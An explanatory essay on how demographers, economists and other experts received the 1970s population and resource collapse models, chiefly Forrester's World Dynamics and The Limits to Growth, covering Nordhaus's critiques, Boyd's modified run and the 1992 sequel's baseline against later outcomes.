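# Expert criticism of population and resource collapse models in the 1970s and early 1980s

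## The warnings and the models behind them

Between 1968 and 1980, several widely read books and reports warned that the growth of population and industry would end in famine, shortage or collapse. Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, had argued in 1798 that population tends to outrun food. Those who still expected this to happen unless societies deliberately limited births were called neo-Malthusians. Around 1970 they reached a mass audience, and some of them began using computer models.

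The warnings went against the optimism of the previous decade. In *Major Global Modeling Studies* (1982), the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, judged that most long-range forecasters had been optimists until about 1970. The most influential of them, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, expected economic trends to continue "more or less smoothly" for thirty years and beyond.

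In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Paul Ehrlich, a biologist at Stanford, warned that the world already had too many people to feed and that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s. Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), presented a computer model in *World Dynamics* (1971) in which population stops growing in the first half of the twenty-first century because resources dwindle or, if they don't, because of pollution. In *The Limits to Growth*, Meadows, Meadows and colleagues (1972) concluded from a larger model that growth on existing lines would overshoot what the planet can support and then collapse. In October 1973 Arab oil producers cut output and embargoed the United States, and the price of crude roughly quadrupled within months. To many people the crisis seemed to demonstrate that resources had limits, according to the historian Seefried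 (2011) in *Towards The Limits to Growth?*. In 1980 US government agencies advised President Carter in the *Global 2000 Report* that under existing policies the world of 2000 would be more crowded, more polluted and more prone to disruption.

Ehrlich argued in prose, while Forrester and the Meadows team based their arguments on simulations. A good part of the decade's dispute was about what those simulations could prove.

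### The Club of Rome's commission

The Club of Rome began in April 1968, when Aurelio Peccei, an Italian manager with ties to Fiat and Olivetti, brought together thirty scientists, industrialists, economists and officials in Rome. Hecox (1976), in *Limits to Growth Revisited*, credits Peccei more than anyone else with the existence of the club's later study, *The Limits to Growth*. Peccei thought the world was badly managed and needed experts who understood the whole system, as a well-run engineering firm already had.

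The Club's members wanted a way to study poverty, pollution, urban sprawl, inflation and many other issues as one connected problem. Forrester offered them a method at a meeting in Bern in June 1970. *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity* (MacNeil, 2025) recounts that he sketched a model of the world on the flight home. A working program, World1, was ready within weeks, and Club members came to MIT to see it. Their executive committee then set up a one-year research project there, with $250,000 from the Volkswagen Foundation. Forrester revised World1 into World2, the model of *World Dynamics*, instead of joining the project. Dennis Meadows, a former doctoral student of his, directed the project's team of seventeen, which built World3. Donella Meadows, a biophysicist, was lead author of the popular book about World3.

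Before publication, the Club sent a draft to some forty people, most of them its own members. In a commentary at the back of the book, the sponsors wrote that a majority of these readers agreed with its position. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence of what demographers or resource economists thought.

*The Limits to Growth* came out in March 1972 without the equations for its model, World3. The Office of Technology Assessment quotes a critic who blamed the client for the rush to publish. According to Wolfram's *World3*, the documentation for a modern version of the model, the full account followed in 1974, in a 637-page volume, whereas Forrester had printed all of World2 in *World Dynamics*. A reader in 1972 could therefore rebuild World2 but not World3. *The Limits to Growth* still sold over 10 million copies in thirty languages, by MacNeil's account.

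### One loop, in numbers

Forrester had trained in automatic control, the engineering of self-correcting devices, and from 1956 he applied its ideas at MIT's management school, first to factories and then to cities. This work became system dynamics, a method that represents anything from a firm to a planet as a set of stocks, which Forrester called levels, and the flows that fill or drain them. Brian Hayes, who rewrote World3 line by line for American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012), compares the method's diagrams to an oil refinery, with vats, pipes and valves. At each time step, the computer adds the inflow to each level and subtracts the outflow. The levels also affect the rates of flow, which creates feedback.

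Wolfram's *World2*, a present-day re-coding of Forrester's model, puts world population in 1900 at 1.65 billion, with a "normal" birth rate of 4 percent a year and a normal death rate of 2.8 percent. At these rates, 66 million people are born in the first year and about 46 million die, so the population grows by about 20 million, to 1.67 billion. The next year, the same rates apply to a larger population, and births rise to nearly 67 million. Births form a positive feedback loop, which produces exponential growth, because a larger population has more babies and so grows larger still. Deaths form a negative loop, because a larger population loses more people each year, which slows the growth. The population grows by 1.2 percent a year overall, so it doubles in about 58 years (doubling time is roughly 70 divided by the percentage growth rate).

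With fixed birth and death rates, the population grows like compound interest. The model becomes interesting and contestable when other levels change those rates. In Forrester's *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (1971), the death rate doubles once pollution reaches 20 times its 1970 severity and rises tenfold at 60 times. For a population of 4 billion, with everything else unchanged, the first multiplier raises the annual death rate from 2.8 to 5.6 percent. That means 224 million deaths a year against 160 million births, so a population that was growing now shrinks by 64 million a year. With the second multiplier, more than a quarter of the population dies every year.

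Forrester did not measure those multipliers. System dynamics models, in his words, are "not derived statistically from time-series data"; the modeler writes down how the parts of a system are believed to act on one another, and a computer calculates the consequences. In econometrics, by contrast, economists estimate relationships statistically from data and expect them to fit the record. The Yale economist William Nordhaus attacked World2 on this ground in 1973. Forrester's defense was that legislators already act on vague and shifting mental models, and a computer model at least puts its assumptions where others can inspect them. In his view, people seldom lack data but do lack the ability to see what follows from things they already know. That is a fair case for writing assumptions down, but it does not show that a given multiplier is right.

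### From World2 to World3

World2 has five levels: population, natural resources, capital, pollution and agricultural capital. Hecox calls the last one agricultural capital, but in the equations it is the fraction of all capital that goes to farming. Four of the levels can rise or fall, but natural resources can only shrink, because Forrester treated them as irreplaceable and gave them an outflow but no inflow.

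Forrester started the model in 1900 and adjusted it until its curves passed through estimated conditions in 1970. In the basic run, falling resources then choked off investment, and by 2020 the quality of life, an index built into the model, had dropped far enough to stop population growth. In the next run, which made the model notorious, Forrester cut the use of resources by 75 percent from 1970, as if technology had solved the shortage, and the outcome was worse. Industry kept expanding, pollution built up, and population peaked in 2030 and fell to one-sixth of the peak within twenty years. To get a stable world, Forrester had to make five changes together, starting in 1970, including cuts of 40 percent in the normal rate of investment and 20 percent in the normal rate of food production.

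World3 kept this structure and added detail. By American Scientist's count, it has about 150 equations, of which only 12 describe levels and 21 describe flows. The team divided the population by age, so that a baby has to grow up before having children, and split capital among industry, services and agriculture. They made arable land a separate stock, which farmers can enlarge by clearing land and lose to erosion or cities. They also included delays, which let a growing system pass a limit before anyone feels the effect. Meadows and colleagues illustrated this kind of delay in a side study of the pesticide DDT, in which they supposed that the world began phasing it out in 1970 and stopped using it entirely in 2000. The amount in fish kept rising for more than ten years and did not return to its 1970 level until 1995.

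The remaining equations in World3 mostly link one part of the model to another, and they use more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values. Some of these were based on data. The team assumed that resource use per person in poorer countries would follow the American path, rising steeply and then levelling off, and they had figures on steel and copper to support this. They had almost no data on how worldwide pollution affects life expectancy. They guessed that ten times the present pollution would barely matter and a hundred times would matter greatly, then used sensitivity analysis, trying other curves to see whether the outcome changed. The general pattern held, so they kept the guess. They reasoned that the structure of the loops determines whether a system grows, oscillates or collapses, while the numbers mostly affect the timing.

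### How the standard run collapses

The standard run simulates a world in which nothing important changes, so people's values, investment and childbearing follow the same patterns as between 1900 and 1970. The simulated curves broadly match history for those seventy years, with population rising from 1.6 to 3.5 billion. In 1970 about 95 percent of the original resources remain, enough for 250 years at that year's rate of use.

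But consumption does not stay at that year's rate. If it grows by a fraction r each year, a stock that would last s years at constant consumption lasts only ln(1 + rs)/r years. At 4 percent growth, a rate chosen here for illustration, a 250-year supply lasts 60 years.

In the model, decline begins well before resources run out. As high-grade ores are depleted, mining takes a larger share of capital for the same yield, leaving less of each year's output to invest in new factories. Eventually investment no longer replaces the factories that wear out, and industrial capital shrinks. Farms and hospitals decline with it because they depend on industry for fertilizer, energy and equipment. Population keeps growing for a while, since the parents of the next generation are already alive. Then scarce food and failing health services raise the death rate, and population falls too. Meadows and colleagues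 called this pattern overshoot and collapse.

An obvious reply is that the team had underestimated the resources, so they doubled them. By the formula above, doubling the supply to 500 years buys only 16 more years at 4 percent growth. In the model the extra resources let industry grow until pollution brought on the collapse. The team then added remedies one after another, with most of them starting in 1975:

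| Assumption | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| Standard run | Resource depletion |
| Resources doubled | Pollution |
| Also nuclear power and recycling, with new resource use per unit of output cut to a quarter | Pollution |
| Also pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter | Food shortage |
| Also farm yields doubled | Pollution |
| Also perfect, voluntary birth control | Land erosion, depletion and pollution together |

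Even the last of these runs stops growing before 2100, partly because of how the team represented technology. World3 has no general variable for technology. Each improvement enters as a single step, a fourfold cut or a doubling, while industry keeps compounding. In the run with doubled yields, industrial output quadruples and cancels the fourfold cut in pollution. Much of the later criticism concerns what happens if the improvements compound as well.

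Some runs did not end in collapse. When the team kept births equal to deaths and investment equal to depreciation, and added recycling, pollution control and soil conservation, the model settled into what they called equilibrium. With these policies in force from 1975, population levelled off at about 6 billion around 2050.

### Tendencies, projections and forecasts

Meadows and colleagues' central conclusion from these runs was that if present trends continued, "the limits to growth on this planet will be reached" within a century, and that the most probable result would be "a rather sudden and uncontrollable decline in both population and industrial capacity."

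*The Limits to Growth* said its graphs "are not exact predictions of the values of the variables" in any particular year but "indications of the system's behavioral tendencies only," and it deliberately omitted their vertical scales. Later the book repeated that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction." It added that once collapse began, the model lost whatever validity it had, because the modelers could not say how people would behave by then.

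Both sides often blurred the distinctions that determine whether such disclaimers protect the book. A projection is a calculation of what would follow from stated assumptions, with no claim that those assumptions will hold. Its arithmetic can be wrong, but later events cannot refute it. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, so events can prove it wrong. A scenario is a projection from one chosen set of assumptions, usually compared with projections from others. The Office of Technology Assessment uses slightly different categories. It distinguishes unconditional forecasts, which it equates with predictions, from conditional forecasts that hold only under given assumptions and exploratory forecasts that cover many possibilities.

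*The Limits to Growth* contains extrapolations, scenarios and forecasts. It presents a table of national incomes in 2000 as pure extrapolation and says the figures will almost certainly not come true. Its world population of 5.8 billion in 2000 is part of a scenario in which families shrink to replacement size by that year. Elsewhere, it forecasts that unless deaths rise sharply, readers "can look forward to" a population of around 7 billion in 2000. The actual population that year was about 6.1 billion.

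The standard run was built as a scenario. But *The Limits to Growth* also states that, without major change in the present system, growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest," and Hayes, in *American Scientist*, finds the book full of such blunt statements despite its disclaimers. The most reasonable reading is that the book claims to predict the shape of the curves but not their dates or heights. It makes the comparison with a ball thrown in the air, which one can be sure will come down without knowing where. On that reading, critics can challenge the argument by showing that the shape follows from doubtful assumptions, but not merely by finding a wrong date.

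The sales figures and the sponsors do not show whether specialists in population, food, minerals and economic growth thought at the time that collapse was likely. The answer matters in arguments about AI because some people cite the 1970s as a time when experts agreed on a catastrophe that never came, and take this as a reason to discount warnings now. If most of the relevant experts rejected the forecasts when they first appeared, the 1970s do not support that argument.

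## How reviewers received The Limits to Growth in 1972 and 1973

Economists began attacking *The Limits to Growth* on the day of its launch, 2 March 1972, and most of the social scientists who reviewed it over the next eighteen months were hostile. Newspaper columnists, natural scientists and engineers gave it the warmest support.

### The launch and the missing report

Club of Rome members started talking about the results well before publication. Anthony Lewis of the *New York Times* wrote two columns on the results in January. According to Hecox, a new research organization called Potomac Associates acquired the rights to a popular version late in 1971. It hired an editor and an illustrator to rework Donella Meadows's draft, then hired a public relations firm.

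The campaign put the story on the front page of the *New York Times* on 27 February. Its launch article, which Creative Computing (1976) reprinted, reported that the simulated world ground to a halt even with "unlimited" resources, pollution control, better farming and effective birth control. The Xerox Corporation paid for a symposium at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington on 2 March, which 250 invited guests attended. They included a cabinet secretary, according to the Los Angeles Times' *25 Years After 'Limits to Growth,' the Earth Betters the Experts*. Hecox considered the structure and conclusions of Forrester's *World Dynamics* essentially the same as those of *The Limits to Growth*, but Forrester's book had reached few ordinary readers the year before, mostly because it received less publicity.

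Hecox judged that few of the first reactions came from people who had read the book carefully. Those who tried had no equations to check because the technical report had not yet been published. A few groups of critics did get drafts, including the University of Sussex researchers who published *Models of Doom* in 1973. *Nature*, edited by John Maddox, ran a piece on the book titled "Another Whiff of Doomsday", and both *Nature* and *The Economist* disputed the decision to publish so early. The Meadows team thought the message was too urgent to wait and did not expect later revisions of the model to change their broad conclusions.

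### The supporters

Lewis thought *The Limits to Growth* was likely to be "one of the most important documents of our age." The publisher printed other praise on the back cover, but the sociologist McGinnis (1973) pointed out in *Silly, yet important book* that none of it came from a social scientist.

James Coleman, a sociologist at Johns Hopkins University who sat on President Nixon's science advisory committee, took the book seriously. In a letter to Nixon's science adviser a month after the launch, Coleman (1972) called the problems serious and of an order that mankind had not addressed before. He endorsed research into them, though not the book's forecast, and suggested a large contract with an organization like RAND. In a draft statement that May, he argued against leaving the matter to markets because a resource's price may rise only just before it runs out, while a substitute can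 take years to develop. He also thought that part of the public's concern came from a fascination with apocalypse.

Some natural scientists went further, though in print they defended Forrester's model. Martin Shubik, an economist at Yale, had reviewed *World Dynamics* harshly in *Science* in December 1971. In April 1972, Richard Goodwin and William Niering, botanists at Connecticut College, and Harold Hemond of the Coast Guard Academy replied in a letter. They said that Forrester's conclusions matched those of others who had tried to view the environment as a whole, and that even a crude model can lead to better models.

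In the same issue, Dennis Gabor, a Nobel laureate in physics and a member of the Club of Rome, made the bolder claim that Forrester's assumptions were plausible and that changing the details barely changed the results. He wrote that the rational way to reject the model would be to show that its output depended critically on its inputs, and that as far as he knew no critic had tried.

Shubik replied that the burden of proof lay with the model's proponents, and that Forrester's books contained no evidence that the results were insensitive to the assumptions. He also argued that insensitivity could be a flaw, since a model that hardly responds to changes in its numbers is probably built on the wrong variables. A very sensitive model, he added, would need more accurate data than anyone was likely to have. Shubik supported modeling and wanted an effort on the scale of the space program, but he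 feared that Forrester would start a fad for grossly simplified models and that the reaction against it would set the field back.

### Compounding needs and one-off remedies

The economists Allen Kneese and Ronald Ridker published their objection in the *Washington Post* on the day of the book's launch, according to the review essay *Disaster Postponed* (1972). They accused the team of biasing its case by "letting some things grow exponentially and others not." In the model, population, capital and pollution grew exponentially, while technology improved in separate steps, if at all.

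A month later Peter Passell, Marc Roberts and Leonard Ross (1972) made the same argument at length in the *New York Times Book Review*. People remember their article for the verdict "Garbage In, Garbage Out". They also wrote that the model capped its remedies at one doubling of reserves, one doubling of crop yields and a three-quarters cut in emissions, but put no cap on needs, which were therefore bound to outgrow the remedies.

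If industrial output grows by 4 percent a year, the growth cancels a one-time three-quarters cut in pollution per unit of output in about 35 years. If pollution per unit instead falls by 4 percent every year, total pollution declines slightly each year (1.04 × 0.96 is a little under 1), however large the economy becomes. Similarly, if the amount of ore used shrinks by a fraction d each year, all future use adds up to about 1/d times the present year's use. A stock that would last 250 years at today's rate therefore never runs out if use falls by at least 0.4 percent a year.

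The answer then depends on whether such improvements can keep compounding. Passell and his co-authors cited econometric estimates that technical progress was growing exponentially, and said the Meadows team had to discredit those estimates. But an estimate of technical progress in general does not show that pollution per unit of output can fall by 4 percent a year for a century, which would leave it below 2 percent of its starting level. Their objection to the cap on pollution control was stronger because, by their account, existing techniques could already cut pollution by three-quarters.

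Parenti (2012), defending the book in *The Nation*, called the economists' attacks dishonest because several of its scenarios did allow for unlimited resources, pollution controls and better farming. This does not answer Kneese and Ridker, because those scenarios introduce the remedies as single steps, which is what the two economists objected to. Parenti has a better case against the *Times* reviewers, who wrote that every simulation ended in collapse. By his count, seven of the book's twelve scenarios collapsed, one half-collapsed and the rest reached equilibrium, although the model reached equilibrium only when growth stopped.

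Passell, Roberts and Ross also objected that the model had no prices. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, which leads people to use less of it, switch to something cheaper, look for new deposits and pay for research. Resource prices had stayed low, so the reviewers saw little sign of coming shortages. Coleman's point about late warnings is the natural reply, and the low prices of 1972 could not settle which of them was right. The reviewers also predicted that the world would probably tap controlled nuclear fusion as a virtually infinite source of energy within fifty years, but no fusion plant was supplying electricity by then.

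These reviewers thought zero population growth made good sense and that ecologists were right to alarm people. But they worried that polluters would welcome the book's claim that pollution control was useless unless growth stopped. They argued that a government strong enough to forbid new investment could simply make factories clean their smoke.

Other economists criticized the method and priorities of *The Limits to Growth*. Carl Kaysen, in a *Foreign Affairs* review titled "The Computer That Printed Out W\*O\*L\*F\*", complained that system dynamics reinvented economics and demography in a few equations. Wilfred Beckerman and Mahbub ul Haq, a World Bank economist, thought distant dangers would draw attention away from immediate ones such as famine. Haq added that fertility was already falling in 56 of the 66 countries with accurate data, and expected world population growth to slow from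 about 1980. Hecox accepted the figures but noted that population would still grow much larger before any slowdown took effect.

Robert Solow, Forrester's colleague at MIT, wrote in 1973 that Forrester was either the Christopher Columbus or the Dr. Strangelove of the business. Solow argued that Forrester's conclusions came from his assumptions, one of which was that population grows faster as incomes rise. *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*, a 2026 essay by eoinaldo, explains that birth rates had instead fallen as countries developed and went through the demographic transition. One exception among the economists was Robert Heilbroner, who accepted that collapse was possible and complained mainly that the modelers offered no way to avoid it.

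### Boyd's modified run

In August 1972, four months after Gabor's challenge, Robert Boyd published in *Science* the kind of test that Gabor had said no critic had tried. He rebuilt World2 on the assumptions of a technological optimist. Forrester's model has no level for technology, so Boyd added one that accumulates over time, raising food output and reducing the resources that production uses and the pollution it causes. With this change the model no longer collapsed. McGinnis wrote that Boyd had tinkered a bit with the equations and converted "Forrester's cataclysm into utopia."

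In Forrester's run with lower resource use, pollution became the limit instead. In Boyd's version, technology also reduces pollution and keeps improving while industry grows, so removing one limit no longer makes the model hit the next one.

Boyd had no better evidence for his technology curve than Forrester had for his pollution multipliers, so his run is no reason to expect abundance. It does refute Gabor's claim that the results were insensitive to the assumptions. An optimist and a pessimist could each enter their own assumptions into World2 and get a forecast that matched them, so the model could not show which of them was right. In the same month Oerlemans, Tellings and De Vries reported in *Nature* that adding social feedback to the model also gave a more hopeful outcome. Nordhaus published his own tests of World2 the following year.

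The Meadows team called faith in technology the most common and most dangerous reaction to their work, because technology can relieve the symptoms of growth without addressing its cause. This is a reason to doubt Boyd's curve, but it rests on a judgment about technology that the team built into World3, not on a result from running the model.

### A demographer's journal and the carbon dioxide curve

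McGinnis reviewed *The Limits to Growth* in *Demography*, a leading journal of population research, in May 1973. He called the book silly because of its methods but important because of its subject, sponsors and likely influence. He also thought that its conclusions "become inescapable" when stated with more sobriety and caution.

Some of McGinnis's criticisms were mistaken. He believed that the team had set population and capital to follow exponential curves through time, and remarked that any fool knows that what goes in exponential comes out exponential. In World3, however, the growth rates respond to food, pollution and resources. He also complained that the model had no age distribution, but it did divide the population by age. The promised technical report was still unpublished, as McGinnis noted, so he had only the popular book to work from, and the team's critics had to guess at details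 of the model.

McGinnis made a stronger point when he asked why nobody had tried other curves. The demographer Nathan Keyfitz had fitted two curves to United States census counts from 1800 to 1910, one exponential and one logistic, in which growth slows as the population nears a ceiling. Both matched the past about equally well but gave drastically different futures. A good match with the years 1900 to 1970 therefore could not show that World3's projections were right. McGinnis preferred the logistic curve for human populations because he assumed that people can recognize a limit and have fewer children as they approach it.

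McGinnis then tested one of the book's graphs, which plots carbon dioxide in the air from 1860 to 2000. He took it to be an extrapolation from thirteen annual readings at Mauna Loa in Hawaii between 1958 and 1970. He fitted his own curve to the readings by the standard method of least squares, and it accounted for 97 percent of their variation. Extended to 2000, his curve gave 344 parts per million, compared with roughly 378 in the book. The measured value in 2000 was about 370, according to eoinaldo, which is about 8 parts per million below the book's figure and about 26 above McGinnis's.

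Meadows and colleagues put the current rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide at about 0.2 percent a year. Starting from about 325 parts per million in 1970, steady growth at that rate gives 345 in 2000, almost exactly McGinnis's figure. The team's higher number came from calculations of how carbon dioxide moves between the air, the oceans and living things as people go on burning fossil fuels. Fuel use kept growing, and the concentration rose faster than it had in the 1960s. McGinnis's curve fitted thirteen years of data very well but predicted the next thirty poorly, because it left out what was causing the rise. The book's success here is weak evidence about World3, since the graph illustrated one pollutant and was not an output of the model.

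### An AI pioneer's view

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote a short note on the book in a file dated 8 October 1973. McCarthy (1973) thought the simulations' conclusions followed from their assumptions, and that one could probably show this mathematically without a computer.

McCarthy's main objection was that the model left out demand. In the model, industry reinvests a fixed share of its output, so it keeps expanding whether or not anyone wants more goods. He compared the book's advice to telling a hungry man to stop eating his soup because ten more hours of eating would kill him, even though the man will stop once he is full. McCarthy agreed that the population and its use of materials would eventually have to level off. He expected this to happen as people's wants were met, but did not say how soon.

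McCarthy also disliked simulating the world as a single unit. He wrote that shortages of food, energy or raw materials strike particular countries at particular times, and those countries then have to respond. Forrester had argued the reverse in a 1971 talk to the National Council of Churches. He said that because trade moves goods from places with a surplus to places that are short, all countries would reach the limits at about the same time, with no earlier case to learn from. Nine days after the date on McCarthy's file, Arab producers began cutting oil output. The price rose for importers everywhere at once, much as Forrester would have expected, but the cause was a political decision rather than an exhausted resource, and each government chose its own response.

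## Nordhaus against Forrester's World Dynamics

In *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data*, a 28-page paper published in the *Economic Journal* in December 1973, William Nordhaus criticized World2, the model in Forrester's book (Nordhaus 1973). Nordhaus was a Yale economist who would win the Nobel prize in economics in 2018. Later writers often describe the paper as an attack on *The Limits to Growth*, which used a different model, World3. Ugo Bardi, a chemist at the University of Florence who defends both models, does this in *Why Economists Can't Understand Complex Systems* (Resilience, 2018), though he notes that the direct target was Forrester's book.

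Nordhaus told the journalist Willem Oltmans that he chose World2 because it was the only one of the models that outsiders could generally get. Oltmans (1974) published the interview in *On Growth*, along with one with Forrester. Nordhaus himself did not keep the two models separate in his interview. He attributed the same error about population to both, adding "I think" when he came to the Meadows version, World3. Some of his objections apply to World3, but others apply less well or not at all.

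Forrester had seen the critique before publication because copies were circulating privately in Europe and North America. He told Oltmans that it alleged three major and three minor errors in *World Dynamics*, and that every allegation came from a blunder by the reviewer, such as mistaking a function for its derivative or reading a variable in the wrong units. Forrester, Low and Mass (1974) published the formal reply, *The Debate on World Dynamics*, the following year.

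### Equations without estimates

Nordhaus counted 43 variables in World2, connected by 22 nonlinear relationships and several linear ones, and said that "not a single relationship or variable is drawn from actual data." He told Oltmans that until somebody checked the model against evidence, it might as well describe an ant colony or life on Mars. He and James Tobin, a senior colleague at Yale, had studied how population growth, scarcer resources and slower technical progress would affect American consumption. They used one or two equations at a time and fitted them to American data. Nordhaus preferred small models because he thought nobody could understand a model as large as Forrester's.

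In his Resilience essay, Bardi answers that Forrester did use data, since he chose the model's constants so that its curves would agree with history. Bardi adds that Newton did not find the law of gravitation by fitting curves either. Newton proposed a law, calculated the orbits it implied and found that they matched those of the planets. The comparison is fair about where a theory may come from, but the evidence for the two theories differs. Newton's law matched the motions of many bodies with one adjustable constant, whereas Forrester adjusted World2 until it passed through the conditions of 1970. A model's agreement with the figures used to tune it is much weaker evidence. Bardi also quotes John Sterman, a leading system dynamicist, who called it "sloppy and lazy" to ignore numerical data or to skip statistical tools where they are appropriate.

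Bardi thinks Nordhaus later retreated, because in 1992 Nordhaus acknowledged that the modelers seemed to have calibrated some equations to data. But that remark was about *The Limits to Growth*, while his 1973 charge was against World2, so the two statements are compatible.

Allen (1975) was not involved in the dispute, and her criticism was similar to Nordhaus's but milder. In *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, she examined two modified versions of Forrester's model. She concluded that Forrester and Meadows overstated its value as a policy tool and that such models needed much more scientific work before governments could rely on them.

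### Population growth and income

Like Solow, Nordhaus objected to World2's assumption that population grows faster as people get richer. If that were true, every gain in income would bring more people to share it, until everyone was back on the edge of starvation. He told Oltmans that almost every empirical study had found that population growth falls with affluence.

Nordhaus plotted data for several countries against their national product, next to a curve he called Forrester's assumption. The data clearly did not fit the curve. But the curve showed how population in World2 responds to non-food consumption when population density, pollution and food per head stay constant, and these had not stayed constant in the countries he plotted.

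Forrester and colleagues centered their reply on this point. They wrote that Nordhaus had compared a single relationship with a historical record that also reflected several other influences. Suppose, for illustration, that rising income alone adds half a percentage point to annual population growth, while the crowding that comes with development subtracts a full point. Population growth will then slow by half a point as a country develops, which is consistent with a model in which income alone raises growth. To test the income relationship, Nordhaus would have had to compare countries that were equally crowded, polluted and well fed, or else run the whole model and examine its output. Forrester and his colleagues did run it, and their plot of birth rates against national product had roughly the shape of the historical data.

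Forrester was right about the validity of the test. Myrtveit re-examined the comparison three decades later and came to the same conclusion, according to Resilience. *The World Model Controversy* (Myrtveit, 2005) found that the two camps differed over facts, theories, principles and values, and did not blame the whole quarrel on one side's mistakes. Lane, a system dynamicist, sides more strongly with Forrester. His *New Truths Begin as Heresies* (2019) praises the reply for patiently picking apart Nordhaus's errors and says that people in his field are rightly encouraged to read the two papers together as an exercise.

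The reply does not show that Forrester's assumption about income was correct. If higher income by itself speeds up population growth, then something else that accompanies development, such as crowding or pollution, must slow it. In the demographic transition, development itself lowers birth rates. Both accounts predict slower growth in richer countries, so a rough match with the historical record cannot show which is right. But Forrester's account implies that population will grow again if a society relieves crowding and pollution, while under the demographic transition growth can end without hardship.

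Nordhaus's test was faulty, but later experience supports the relationship he was defending. The average number of births per woman worldwide fell from nearly five around 1970 to about 2.3 in the early 2020s, and it fell in thinly populated countries as well as crowded ones. His objection was weaker against World3, because the Meadows team had included a variable for the number of children couples want.

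Nordhaus also built a simplified version of World2 to test how much the assumption mattered. When he replaced rapid population growth with no growth or a slight decline, he told Oltmans, the result was "absolutely different", with people becoming richer than they had ever been. This reverses Forrester's outcome, but neo-Malthusians could have welcomed it, since they too thought ending population growth would do a great deal of good. They disagreed with Nordhaus about whether growth would end without deliberate limits.

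### Technology, prices and blast furnaces

Nordhaus criticized World2 for leaving out technical progress, which economists measure as the growth in output from a given quantity of labor, capital, land and resources. Citing work by John Kendrick and Edward Denison, he put it at between 1.5 and 3 percent a year over the previous century.

Forrester told Oltmans that he had not anticipated this reaction. A sentence in *World Dynamics* defines capital to include education and research results as well as buildings, roads and factories. He had combined them because they behave alike. Knowledge and machines both help to produce more of their own kind, and knowledge decays unless each generation pays to relearn it. Both also raise living standards and farm yields.

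World2 did contain technology, but in a form that limits what an invention can do. More capital in World2 means more pollution, so a better chimney filter has to be modeled as if it were another factory. Forrester's definition excludes the cleaner, thriftier production that Boyd added in 1972. When Oltmans suggested that technology grows more slowly than population or the economy, Nordhaus replied that nobody could say for sure what rate would be enough, though by 1992 he had a formula for it.

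Nordhaus and Forrester were closer on prices than they sounded. Nordhaus compared the people in World2 to lemmings because prices do not rise as resources run down, and firms do not economize or recycle. Forrester answered that a price cannot put more ore into the earth's crust and only determines who gets what is left. He said that World2 already represented the physical cause of a rising price, since poorer deposits take more capital and labor to work, which lowers the standard of living. He also expected that adding prices and finance would make the model less stable, because people mismanage money at least as badly as anything else. He quoted Henry Wallich, another Yale economist, in support. Wallich had doubted in *Fortune* that prices would reflect distant shortages far enough in advance.

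Nordhaus accepted that prices would not protect clean air and water, which nobody owns, but he expected the prices of coal, oil and ores to push firms toward plentiful substitutes. Two decades later he wrote that a price system "can signal absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it," which is close to what Forrester had said. World2 left out substitution, which was a real gap, but adding prices would fill it only if substitutes existed. The argument about prices therefore depends on how easily labor, capital and common materials can replace scarce ones.

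Nordhaus also thought it absurd that doubling both the blast furnaces and the ore fields in World2 would quadruple the output of pig iron. Economists usually assume constant returns to scale, meaning that twice the inputs give twice the output. Bardi replies in his Resilience essay that Nordhaus looked at one equation and forgot that its interaction with all the others would restore sensible returns. This defense fails because "returns to scale" refers to how output changes when the inputs change and everything else stays fixed. Nordhaus was wrong to hold the rest of the model fixed when he compared a curve with historical data, but doing so is correct when measuring returns to scale.

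Forrester's remarks on falling ore quality suggest a better defense. If the resource term in World2 represents the richness of the remaining ore, then raising it means richer ore rather than more of the same ore. Twice as many furnaces working much richer ore could well produce four times as much iron.

The reply appeared in *Policy Sciences*, a journal outside economics, so many economists who read the attack probably never saw the reply. Bardi's essay states that the editor of the *Economic Journal* refused to publish it. But in a passage the essay reprints from his 2011 book, Bardi says he has no record that Forrester submitted it there. He infers a refusal because that journal was the obvious place to respond. Lane repeats Bardi's question about why the reply appeared elsewhere but offers no further evidence of a refusal.

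### Lethal Model 2 and the 1992 baseline

In 1992 Donella and Dennis Meadows and Jørgen Randers, a member of their original team, published a sequel called *Beyond the Limits*. Nordhaus responded in *Lethal Model 2* (1992), this time criticizing World3. His tone toward the authors was friendlier, and he thanked them for their comments. The book printed no equations, so he worked them out from a computer program they had given him.

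Nordhaus found seven changes to the model since 1972. In the new version, for example, soil wore out faster, couples wanted fewer children, each unit of output took fewer resources, and industry could invest in controlling pollution. The model still did not include continuous improvement in technology, and its results had hardly changed. The baseline scenario, which succeeded the standard run of 1972, gave dates soon enough for later readers to check.

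| | Baseline scenario of 1992 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Food per head | Peaks in 1994, then falls 40 percent over three decades | Kept rising |
| Industrial output per head | Peaks around 2010, then falls about 4 percent a year | Kept rising, with a brief setback in 2020 |
| Population | Grows until about 2035, then falls by more than half by 2100 | Passed 8 billion in 2022 and was still growing |

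The food result is more damaging because the book came out only two years before the predicted peak. A missed date alone would not refute the book, but its broader forecast also failed. It predicted that unless the world significantly reduced its use of materials and energy, the coming decades would bring an uncontrolled decline in food per head, energy use and industrial production. The world used more materials and energy over the next thirty years, and no such decline occurred.

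Nordhaus also criticized the book's proposal for a sustainable world, which aimed at industrial output of $350 per person a year. The authors put this at about South Korea's level and thought it could support the comforts of Europe. Nordhaus took industrial output to mean national product and pointed out that South Korea's was $7,190 per head. At $350, he argued, people would live as they did in Somalia or Chad. Dennis Meadows told him that the figure referred to consumer goods in 1968 dollars. Nordhaus converted this to about $1,900 of national product per head at 1990 prices, which was still about a tenth of the average in rich countries. He added that the model had no variable for the production of consumer goods. The episode supports his older complaint that the modelers had invented their own economic quantities instead of using ones that others could check.

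### How much technical progress is enough

Nordhaus thought World3 had so many parts that neither its authors nor its critics fully understood its behavior. He therefore built a model small enough to solve by hand, in which output depends on labor, capital, land, natural resources and the level of technology. He measured the importance of each input by its share of income: 0.6 for labor, 0.2 for capital and 0.1 each for land and resources. One percent more labor, with everything else the same, thus raises output by 0.6 percent.

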